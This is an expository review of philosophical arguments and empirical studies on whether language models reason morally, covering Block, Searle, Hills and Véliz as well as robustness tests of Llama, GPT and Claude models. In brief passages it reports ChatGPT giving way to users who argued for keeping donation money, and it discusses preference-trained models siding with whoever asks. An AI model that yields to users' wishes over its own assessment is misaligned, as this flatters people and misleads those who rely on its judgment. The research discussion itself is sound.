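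The verdict itself affected how much emotion people saw in the chatbot, which complicates the idea of a halo effect that starts with a pleasant manner and spreads to everything else. But the experiment combined two styles, two levels of stakes and two verdicts, so there were many combinations that could stand out by chance. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the detailed pattern.

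### Rating a chatbot without reading its advice

Liew and colleagues studied how several impressions of chatbots are related. Their 758 respondents were mostly university students in Malaysia, and two-thirds were 18 to 20 years old. They read about moral dilemmas that young people face, such as conflicts between religious belief and personal choice, and imagined asking a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for advice. Without receiving any advice, they rated how much they agreed with statements about such chatbots, which the researchers adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire and Banks's scale.

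The table shows how strongly each impression was associated with perceived agency and perceived morality, with the other impressions in the model held constant. A value of 0.20 means that people who rated the impression one standard deviation higher rated the outcome 0.20 standard deviations higher on average.

| Impression | Perceived agency | Perceived morality |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |
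| Anthropomorphism | 0.15 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Likeability | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Agency | – | 0.28 |

Respondents who thought chatbots lively or humanlike also tended to see them as autonomous, and those who saw them as autonomous tended to see them as more moral. Likeability and intelligence were associated with morality but not with autonomy. Liew and colleagues suggest that likeability may have a halo effect, where people find a friendly chatbot pleasant and so think its moral guidance is sound. This is plausible, but Godspeed's likeability scale includes kindness. It is reasonable to infer some morality from kindness, so the association need not reflect an error.

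Each effect was small, but together the five impressions explained 30.6% of the variation in perceived morality. Based on the effect sizes that Liew and colleagues report, removing intelligence from the model would lower this figure by about 2.5 percentage points, removing likeability by about 2.4, removing agency by 6, and removing either of the other two by almost nothing. These losses add up to only about 11 points. The remaining 20 or so come from what the impressions have in common, so we can't attribute them to any one impression. We would expect this overlap if many respondents had a general opinion of chatbots that affected most of their answers, but accurate impressions of traits that really go together would also produce it.

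The study also cannot show which impression came first, because respondents answered everything in one sitting. Liew and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a lively chatbot seems autonomous and therefore moral. But someone who already trusted chatbots with moral questions might describe them as autonomous and lively for that reason. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and that a general tendency to give favourable ratings may have affected the results.

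Liew and colleagues changed Banks's scale in a way that could have strengthened that tendency. In the original, the dependency items describe the machine's reliance on programming and human control, so a respondent who agreed with every statement would give it a high score for morality but a low one for agency. Liew and colleagues rewrote these items as positive statements about the chatbot's autonomy, so agreeing with everything now raises both scores. This could create part of the association between agency and morality.

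About three-quarters of respondents used chatbots at least a few times a week, so their answers show something about the reputation of chatbots among young people who use them. They show less about how people rate a particular moral answer, because the survey didn't include any moral arguments to rate.

### Judging an agent that gives no reasons

People can also rate a machine's moral competence highly when it gives no arguments. In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, participants questioned Delphi, a system trained to answer moral questions, to find out whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Some used a web page and others a humanlike robot. Delphi could not justify its verdicts, but both groups rated its moral competence, morality and trustworthiness as high. Participants also faulted it for giving no justifications, and they had little intention of relying on such an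 agent in future.

Delphi gave no reasons for its verdicts, so eloquent reasons can't explain these high ratings. Participants may have been impressed that the verdicts matched their own, or they may have expected very little of a machine. They could also ask follow-up questions that changed the facts of a case, but a high average rating doesn't show that many did. The study also doesn't show how much justifications would have helped, because no participants questioned a version of Delphi that could give them.

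Aharoni and colleagues found a similar reluctance. At the end of their survey, participants rated their willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice at 2.38 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62.

Many people seem to regard morality as a human speciality. In the three studies in *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, a total of 200 participants read impressions of other people's behaviour and estimated how plausible it was that an AI had produced them. They generally found this more plausible for impressions of competence than of morality, although in one study the difference appeared only for good behaviour.

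Participants in *Artificial virtue* (Gamez, Shank and colleagues, 2020) also attributed virtue and vice less strongly to AIs than to humans. They judged humans and AIs described as behaving well or badly in situations that involved truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour, and their explanations were more varied and complex for the AIs. The weaker attributions fit better with doubt about whether a machine has a character at all than with simple dislike of AI, which should have made good machines seem less virtuous but bad machines seem more vicious.

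These participants knew which agents were machines, unlike almost all the raters who found GPT-4 more virtuous than the students. Some of those raters might have changed their minds about GPT-4's virtue once they knew, even if they still thought its answer about the robbery was better.

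## Could something imitate moral reasoning without doing any?

Decades before raters called GPT-4 virtuous, philosophers argued about whether something could give all the right answers without reasoning, and what it would lack if it did. Researchers who test models now face a practical version of this question, the facsimile problem, which is how to tell moral competence from an imitation that gives the same answers.

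People make three different claims about language models, often together. The first is that a model reasons morally, so that its verdicts depend on the relevant considerations. The second is that it understands morality, meaning that it grasps why those considerations make an act right or wrong. The third, and most ambitious, is that it is a moral agent, which can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. The first two can be true of a person who is not fully a moral agent. A ten-year-old may work out that her brother should get the bigger slice of pie because he missed lunch. She has reasoned morally and understood something about fairness, but no court would hold her responsible in the way it would an adult. So an argument that models are not moral agents may not show anything about whether they reason morally.

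### Block's table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

Block imagines the huge but finite set of conversations that people could type in an hour. Programmers pick out every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

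This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it does so only by looking up strings. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The programmers could just as well make Aunt Bertha an authority on right and wrong. The machine would then classify the robbery in the alley as wrong and the rehearsal with a fake gun as acceptable, and give a sensible answer about the gunman who is taking back his own coat. This is a problem for a purely counterfactual definition of moral competence. If we remove the threat and the lack of consent, the machine's verdict changes because the programmers stored a different one for that case. Testing more variations would not reveal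 the lookup. To exclude the machine, the definition must also require a system to work out what difference the threat makes, instead of looking up what somebody else worked out.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, counts against its being intelligent. Block had considered that a machine full of old conversations could be exposed by its inability to discuss this week's news. He answered that the programmers could get around this by making it imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has not heard any news.

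### What a trained network could store

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. At 100 sentences an hour, that allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different one-hour conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is a fair answer when the argument is about a definition. But a table that large can't explain how any existing model works.

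Suppose a moral case can vary in 44 yes-or-no details, such as whether the gun is real and whether the coat belongs to the man holding it. There are then about 17.6 trillion versions of the case. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, too few to store a yes-or-no verdict for every version. A model that judged a large random sample of these versions well would almost certainly be using something more general than stored verdicts.

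That something need not be moral reasoning. Block also describes a hybrid that combines relatively few stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum's program ranked key words. "Father" outranked "everybody", so the program responded to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the user's father. It was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy to talk to it. A language model that combined recall with word associations would be a vastly more sophisticated version of this hybrid. Unlike the full table, a hybrid must fail in some cases, and testers can look for them.

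Block has another example that fits language models better. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. Block argues that the more a performance reproduces someone else's intelligence, the less it shows about the performer's own. But if designers give a machine ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped shape it.

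A trained network seems to fall somewhere between Jones and that machine. Nobody at OpenAI wrote GPT-4's paragraph about the robbery, but GPT-4 learned from text in which many people had condemned robberies. Appiah would deserve the credit if GPT-4 repeated one of his columns, but no particular person would if it dealt well with a case unlike anything in its training data.

### Searle's room

Searle (1980) makes a broader argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and specify which ones to hand back in response to others. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they treat the symbols he returns as answers. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man gets a burned hamburger and storms out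 of the restaurant without paying. With good enough rules, Searle's answers would be as good as a native speaker's, presumably including answers about whether the man should have paid, but he would still not understand any of the story.

In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If he can do this without understanding the story, then running the program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it doesn't understand the story either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* states one of the two main premises as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", meaning that rules for handling symbols do not give the symbols meaning.

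Critics at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The system would then be entirely inside that person, who still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

If this argument works, it also works against language models. Training makes no difference, because someone could in principle use a model's parameters to calculate its next token by hand without knowing what language it was in. For a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, this would take about two trillion additions and multiplications. At one per second, each token would take roughly 63,000 years. Searle's answer to the critics relies on our intuition about what would be going on in the head of someone who did all this, and it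 is hard to see why we should trust that intuition.

Searle's conclusion is also too general to distinguish one model from another. According to Searle, neither the program that prints a stored essay whenever it finds the word "gunpoint" nor the program that works out who threatened whom understands anything at all. But his argument is about understanding, and it leaves open whether a program's verdict depends on the threat.

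Functionalists think that this dependence is most of what matters. They hold that something is a mental state because of what causes it and what it causes. Suppose that descriptions of threats produce a certain state in a model, and that this state combines with information about consent to change the verdict. On a functionalist account of reasoning, the model would then be reasoning about the threat, whatever the model was made of. Block's table is compatible with this view, because it contains only finished conversations and no such state. Searle's argument conflicts with it, because he denies that any program, however organised, is enough for understanding. Someone who accepts Block's argument and rejects Searle's can therefore find out whether a model reasons morally by studying how it works.

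### Understanding why an act is wrong

In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills proposed an account of moral understanding that is easier to test. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes understanding why an act is wrong as something that requires grasping the reasons that make it wrong, and this grasp consists of six abilities. The table applies them to the robbery, which is wrong because the gunman threatened a man's life to take what the man had not agreed to give. The tests and the last column are illustrations, not part of Hills's account.

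| Ability | A test for a model | Could it pass from memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Explain why the robbery was wrong, then ask which facts the explanation relies on | Probably |
| Explain in one's own words | Ask for an explanation that a child could follow | Easily |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Describe only the threat and the lack of consent | Probably |
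| Do the same in a similar case | Describe a new kind of blackmail | Not if the case is really new |
| Get from the verdict to the reason | State that the robbery was wrong and ask why | Easily |
| Do the same in a similar case | State that the blackmail was wrong and ask why | Not if the case is really new |

Researchers could test a model for all six abilities. The two that involve similar cases matter most, because they separate understanding from a true belief taken on trust. Suppose a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, and you take their word for it. If your friend is right and trustworthy, you may know that eating meat is wrong, but you could not explain why or say whether eating eggs is wrong too. Even if your friend also told you the reason, you might be able to repeat it but not apply it to eggs.

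Hills borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sounds a lot like a mediocre language model. Peter is committed to avoiding sexism and can recognise blatant cases. He can sometimes see that a subtler case is sexist when someone explains it, but he is bad at applying the word "sexist" to new cases himself. He has plenty of true moral beliefs, and his main weakness is in extending them.

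Models learn about morality from what people have written, but this alone doesn't put them in Peter's position. Hills thinks people develop these abilities through practice, and training on an enormous number of examples is arguably a kind of practice. Block's table is a harder problem because it would pass every test in the list. Hills also requires the person to judge that the act is wrong and that the reason given is why, and a sceptic will deny that the table, or a language model, judges anything. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence of moral understanding in Hills's sense only if we already have some reason to think the answers don't come from a table or a bag of tricks.

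*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-person experience matters for moral understanding. Someone who has had a gun pointed at them may know something about the robbery that no explanation conveys.

### Feeling and moral reasons

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires experience. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that acts exactly as a moral person would but feels nothing. In Véliz's view, moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons. Another person's pain can be such a reason only for someone who understands what pain is, which takes some experience of pain. Véliz concludes that because algorithms feel nothing, they cannot act for that reason and are not moral agents.

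If you tell a moral zombie that it is standing on your foot and that this hurts, it will step off. Véliz doubts that it does so for the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. An agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, though, since people who have never given birth can feel for a woman in labour.

Functionalists about morality object that being a moral agent is nothing more than acting like one. Véliz replies that the imitation will fail, because programmers can only write rules that stand in for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry, for example, would stop a robot from vaccinating children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccination, but they would always miss others. Véliz also argues that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame for the harm they do.

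The prediction about rules fits hand-written programs better than language models. A current model can explain why a child's tears are no reason to skip a vaccination, although nobody wrote that exception into it. Véliz's worry does apply to training, which uses human approval as a proxy for moral quality. The concern about blame is a strong reason to be careful about how the law treats AI, but it is not evidence about what the systems are. Véliz might reject that distinction, since she has argued that we care who is a moral agent mainly because we need to know whom to hold accountable.

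Véliz also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. The later donation experiment by Maier and colleagues appears to contradict this. ChatGPT became much less demanding, without being reprogrammed, when it talked to people who wanted to keep much of the money. It may have responded to their reasons or just given in to the people.

The premise about pain is more persuasive for some wrongs than for others. If an election clerk secretly throws away one valid vote in a race decided by thousands of votes, nobody feels any pain, and it is not obvious why anyone would need to have felt pain to see that this is wrong. Véliz can answer that a being without feelings could not care about elections either. Here the argument draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. If this claim about motivation is true, it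 shows that a model would not act for moral reasons, which matters for agency, but the model's verdict about the clerk could still depend on the fact that the vote was valid.

### What psychopaths know

Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since they can discuss moral arguments without showing remorse or sympathy. How much psychopaths understand about morality is disputed. Psychologists often test this understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but say that hitting would still be wrong. The psychologist James Blair found that a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths tended to say that every act was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. He suspected that they wanted to seem reformed.

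Eyal Aharoni, who later led the experiment with GPT-4, tried to remove that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). The researchers told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those acts. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths' moral knowledge was intact.

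Levy (2013) objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that the prisoners were now doing a different and easier task. They had to say what normal people would consider wrong, not what they themselves considered wrong. An anthropologist can do this for a culture whose morality they reject. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as we would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. Prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did somewhat worse.

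In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write, which is much like the anthropologist's task. GPT-4's ability to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention is therefore weak evidence that it has moral beliefs of its own. Levy proposes a further check for psychopaths. If they have nothing to gain by making a good impression, they should deny that certain rules bind them at all. The equivalent for a model is less clear, because it may not have a private view to report. We can at least compare its moral judgments with what it does when carrying out a task.

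The research on psychopaths is also more mixed than the comparison suggests. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* states its conclusion in its title, but *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy does affect judgments about causing emotional distress. Its explanation is that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling much. If so, some psychopaths reason competently about moral principles without fully understanding or caring about other people's fear, which would make them a poor example of people who cannot reason morally.

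Rationalists ground morality in reason and deny that feeling is what matters. Immanuel Kant described a man whose sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy but who still helps people because it is his duty. Kant thought this man's help had genuine moral worth, while help that came only from a warm temperament did not. Véliz could point out that the man has suffered and so knows what suffering is. Kant's view is also demanding for language models, because it requires an agent that recognises a principle as binding on itself. Someone who held this view would look for that recognition in a model, whether or not the model could feel.

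### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, compares two people who rely on apps. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment he would probably survive for another decade with a reduced quality of life, but if the doctors withhold it, his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow expects us to find this a caricature of moral thought, but to have no objection when Brian uses an app to calculate the interest on his mortgage.

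Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but only Adam can make his own decision, and the remorse will be his if it turns out badly. Advice on such a decision also carries weight partly because of the adviser's own life, so the same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced the choice and banal on a tea towel. Sparrow thinks machines have no such lives, and cannot make sense of the idea of guilt blighting a machine's life. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and can at most advise us the way a book does.

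Much of the problem in this story lies with Adam. He would be almost as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt and obeyed her without thinking, and Sparrow agrees that human advice would not relieve him of responsibility. Hills's account helps explain the fault, which is that Adam accepted a verdict without grasping the reasons for it. If the app had pointed out something he overlooked and he had thought it through, using it would seem much less objectionable.

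The argument about remorse is stronger against the claim that a machine is a moral agent than against the claim that it reasons. Sparrow would resist separating these claims, because on this view shallow or sentimental thinking is itself a way of getting a moral question wrong. Still, if Adam learned from an anonymous note what his father had once said about life support, he would have a relevant consideration, whoever or whatever had written the note.

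### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for talk that shows no concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Bullshit "need not be false", Frankfurt notes in a passage quoted on the blog Language Log, so GPT-4's paragraph about the robbery could be bullshit even though it is sound. Aharoni and colleagues raise the possibility that models bullshit convincingly about morality.

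Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the output of language models in general is at least soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. The argument's main premise is that these programs cannot be concerned with truth, and that their developers designed them to produce text that appears to show that concern.

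Whether the charge of bullshit matters depends on what "concern" means. If it means caring, models probably lack it, but so do calculators, and we trust those because their answers depend on the numbers we enter. If "concern" instead means that something in the system adjusts the answer to fit the facts, whether a model has it is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by topic. Even in this second sense, the charge has some force, because preference training rewards answers that people approve of. If a model's answers supported whichever side of a family quarrel was asking, they would deserve to be called bullshit whether or not the model could care about anything.

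### Holding machines to human standards

Much of this criticism assumes that people reach moral verdicts by considering reasons. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that they usually don't. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention birth defects until someone reminds them of the contraception, and often end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt concluded that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people make up the reasons afterwards, largely to persuade others.

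Psychologists still argue about this example. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the couple would be unharmed. If so, their objections about harm were sincere, not invented. Haidt also acknowledged that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict, for instance when their intuitions conflict.

If Haidt is even partly right, it is unfair to dismiss GPT-4 just because it gave its verdict on the robbery before its reasons, since the student may have done the same. A model's verdict could depend on the right considerations even if its stated reasons are not the real ones, just as a person's flash of horror at the robbery can be a response to the gun even if they improvise the explanation afterward. But Haidt's work cannot show that models reason morally. If people often fail to reason, the standard for matching them is lower, but that isn't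 evidence about what happens inside a model.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), describe two ways of being unfair to language models. One is to take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something incidental got in the way, such as a confusing instruction. We make allowances for people who are tired or have misread the question. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem as not genuine because it differs from the human way. Block would agree that this second way is unfair. In the 1981 paper, Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our movies but process information quite differently from us, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

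Véliz and Sparrow would say that their requirements are not arbitrary in this way, because pain and remorse are part of what morality is about. That is a serious answer about moral agency, but a critic who applies it to moral reasoning would have to say which step in judging the robbery a system without feelings cannot carry out. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining carefully designed behavioural experiments with studies of the mechanisms inside models, so that researchers can identify a model's own way of solving a problem before deciding whether it counts as reasoning.

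## Do models' moral judgments follow the morally relevant facts?

If a model judges the robbery in the alley by the threat and the lack of consent, its verdict should change when those facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Researchers can check both without settling what understanding is or whether a machine needs feelings. This idea is central to Haas and colleagues' *Nature* article, a roadmap for testing moral competence that also describes three obstacles.

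One difficulty is the facsimile problem, which researchers describe in slightly different ways. Freire and colleagues emphasise that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data, and Libert and colleagues that it may lack stable commitments behind its answers. These two possibilities call for different tests. Asking the same question in many ways can expose unstable commitments, but it might not detect a model that reliably reproduces a pattern from its training data.

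Another difficulty is moral multidimensionality. A verdict usually depends on several considerations that interact, and cases also contain facts with no moral bearing. A promise normally counts for something, but for much less if someone extracted it with a threat. So a tester can't measure how much weight a model gives to a promise in one case and assume it gives promises the same weight in every other case.

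Haas and colleagues also raise the problem of pluralism, since moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life. According to UAB Reporter, they think we may need a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the roadmap recommends that a model with many users accommodate several sets of moral commitments rather than hold just one. This makes inconsistency harder to interpret. A model that approves of assisted dying in one conversation and disapproves in the next may be unstable or may be reflecting a real disagreement among people.

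*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas, gives some reason to doubt the more generous interpretation. The models agreed with people where people mostly agreed with each other, but did not reproduce the spread of opinion where people were divided. They also relied on a narrower range of values than people did.

### A test that works against association

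To address the facsimile problem, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, meant to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, meant to find positive evidence that a model bases its answers on relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter, the adversarial questions are ones that models have not seen before and that make it harder for them to guess the answer we want. In the confirmatory tests, testers could vary the details of each question, changing some that are morally relevant and some that are not.

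One example in the roadmap is artificial insemination that makes a father and his child half-brothers, which happens if an infertile man's own father donates the sperm. Most writing about such family ties is about incest, which nearly everyone condemns, so a model that relied on association would probably condemn the donation too. But the donation involves no sex between relatives, and everyone concerned may have agreed to it.

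*Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford class, presents two versions of a similar case. In one, a man insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's explicit consent. A model that gives the same verdict on both has missed something important. Condemning the donation does not by itself prove imitation, because some religious traditions reject donor sperm altogether. The change in verdict between versions is therefore more informative than either verdict alone.

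The versions on the slides differ in whether there is sex, whether the husband knows and whether he agrees. If a model approves of the clinic and condemns the secret arrangement, we know it responds to at least one of these differences, but not which one. A better test would change one morally relevant fact and, separately, one irrelevant detail.

Suppose the donation always takes place at a clinic and the wife always agrees. In half the versions the husband agrees too, and in the other half his wife and father hide it from him. The story either describes the donation plainly or also mentions that the man raising the child will be its half-brother. This detail follows from the rest of the story, so it adds no new fact, but it brings incest to mind. The table gives invented figures for how often a model calls the donation wrong.

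| Wording | Husband agrees | Husband does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 80% |
| Mentions the half-brother | 40% | 90% |

Hiding the donation from the husband raises condemnation by 70 percentage points under the plain wording and by 50 under the wording that mentions the half-brother, an average of 60. Mentioning the half-brother raises it by 30 points when the husband agrees and by 10 when he doesn't know, an average of 20. This model responds mostly to the relevant fact, but association also affects its verdict. A competent judge's verdict would depend heavily on whether the donation was hidden and hardly at all on the wording.

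Testers need to measure both whether a model's judgments stay the same under rewording and whether they respond to the relevant facts. A model that condemned the donation 95% of the time in all four versions would be perfectly robust to rewording, but it would be ignoring whether the husband agreed. If a model instead condemned any story containing the words "does not know", it would respond strongly to the relevant fact in this story, but it would also wrongly condemn a story in which the husband does not know about his surprise party.

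Wasson and colleagues cite research in which human moral judgments also shifted with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. They consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models.

### Swapping the labels

Most studies have varied the wording but not the facts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that should not matter. The roadmap cites research in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or pick from a list.

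Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study of how models answer "Moral Machine" dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone has to decide who dies. The earlier study had concluded that models share some human preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg repeated it with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 50,000 dilemmas and got almost the same results. But when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

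They traced part of the problem to how the earlier study generated its dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set pets against people, choosing Case 1 saved the pets 6,278 times and the people 2,039 times. A model that always chose Case 1, regardless of who was in the road, would therefore have appeared to prefer pets about 75% of the time.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and posed each one to four open models in 16 ways, for example by reversing the labels, swapping the order of the options or changing the punctuation. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer all 16 times in only 12.6% of cases. This is a harsh standard, because a model with a 13% chance of departing from its first answer on each of the other 15 variations would give the same answer every time in only about 12% of cases.

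For the dilemmas that differed in only one respect, such as the victims' age, Oh and Demberg counted how often the answers to the original question and two altered versions did not all match.

| What differed between the options | Llama 3.1 70B's answers that failed to match |
|---|---|
| People or pets | 16% |
| Number of victims | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

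If the model had chosen at random, its three answers would not all have matched in 75% of cases. It was only slightly more consistent than that on gender, but much more consistent when the choice was between people and pets. An impartial judge has no reason to favor either a man or a woman and must break the tie somehow, so inconsistency in such cases is weak evidence of bad moral judgment. The model also sometimes changed its answer when the options differed in how many would die, which is more worrying.

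Oh and Demberg conclude that the models they tested cannot reason morally about dilemmas. That seems right for Llama 2 7B, whose answers followed the labels, but it is too strong for Llama 3.1 70B, which was most consistent where most people would see a clear moral difference. Oh and Demberg also found that models did well when one option killed people and the other spared them. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and much better ones have replaced them.

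### Putting wrongs in order

Wasson and colleagues tested five newer models between January and April 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. They presented all 21 pairings of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 complete sets of choices for each model and 60 overall. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. This meant switching reasoning off, and it excluded Claude because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities.

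The researchers tested whether the models' judgments were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking from worst to least bad can describe its choices, and it can't have been choosing by how bad each wrong was. In 36 of the 60 sets, the options to which a model gave the higher probability formed a ranking. If coin tosses decided the 21 comparisons between seven items, the chance of a ranking would be about 0.24%, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible outcomes are rankings.

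However, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and sixth in the other. A model could even produce a perfectly transitive ranking without considering the wrongs at all. If the researchers always listed disloyalty before unfairness, unfairness before disrespect and so on, a model that always picked the first description would rank the wrongs in that order, and reversing the order would reverse its ranking.

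GPT-5.2 did best. Its choices formed a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and in six of these it was at least 90% certain about every pair. Its results were the same in both orders at three of the six severity levels. Three of the other models were not consistent at any level.

Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings, so the instability cannot be fully explained as pluralism, in which a model draws on several reasonable rankings. Such a mixture limits how judgments can combine. If a model drawing on one calls A worse than B 90% of the time and B worse than C 90% of the time, each judgment fails in at most 10% of its rankings. Both therefore hold in at least 80%, so the model must call A worse than C at least 80% of the time.

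Averaging hid most of this disorder. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have nearly the same moral ranking, similar to most people's, with violations of physical care at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. An average like this can mislead. If a model calls A worse 90% of the time in one order and 20% in the other, the average is 55%, which looks like a slight preference for A. Even the agreement about physical care is hard to interpret. People had rated those violations as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so the models may have responded to severity, a relevant fact, rather than to the principle.

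### Saying no to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models are more biased than people towards inaction and towards answering "no". The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" also means doing nothing when the question is whether to act. Researchers can detect a bias towards "no" by asking a model both whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but the models too often gave the same answer to both.

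*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) points out that an answer of "no" combines three things: a verdict that rejects what the question proposes, the word "no" itself, and the position of "no" in the list of options. A preference for any of them could lead a model to answer "no" to both questions, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the model has no moral view or that it disapproves of everything.

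Huang separated them by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1.35 million questions based on 20 established dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Endorsing it means answering "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" Huang also varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first.

The largest bias belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. When "yes" came first in the list, the model was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the harmful course if endorsing it required "yes" than if it required "no". Huang's results imply that the gap was about 49 points when "no" came first. The effect of the word is the average of the two gaps, and the effect of its place in the list is half the difference between them:

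word: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

So the model had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward whichever option came last. To test whether it also tended to reject what the question proposed, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied what they stood for. The remaining effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The model's apparently extreme moral disapproval came almost entirely from its biases toward the word "no" and the last option.

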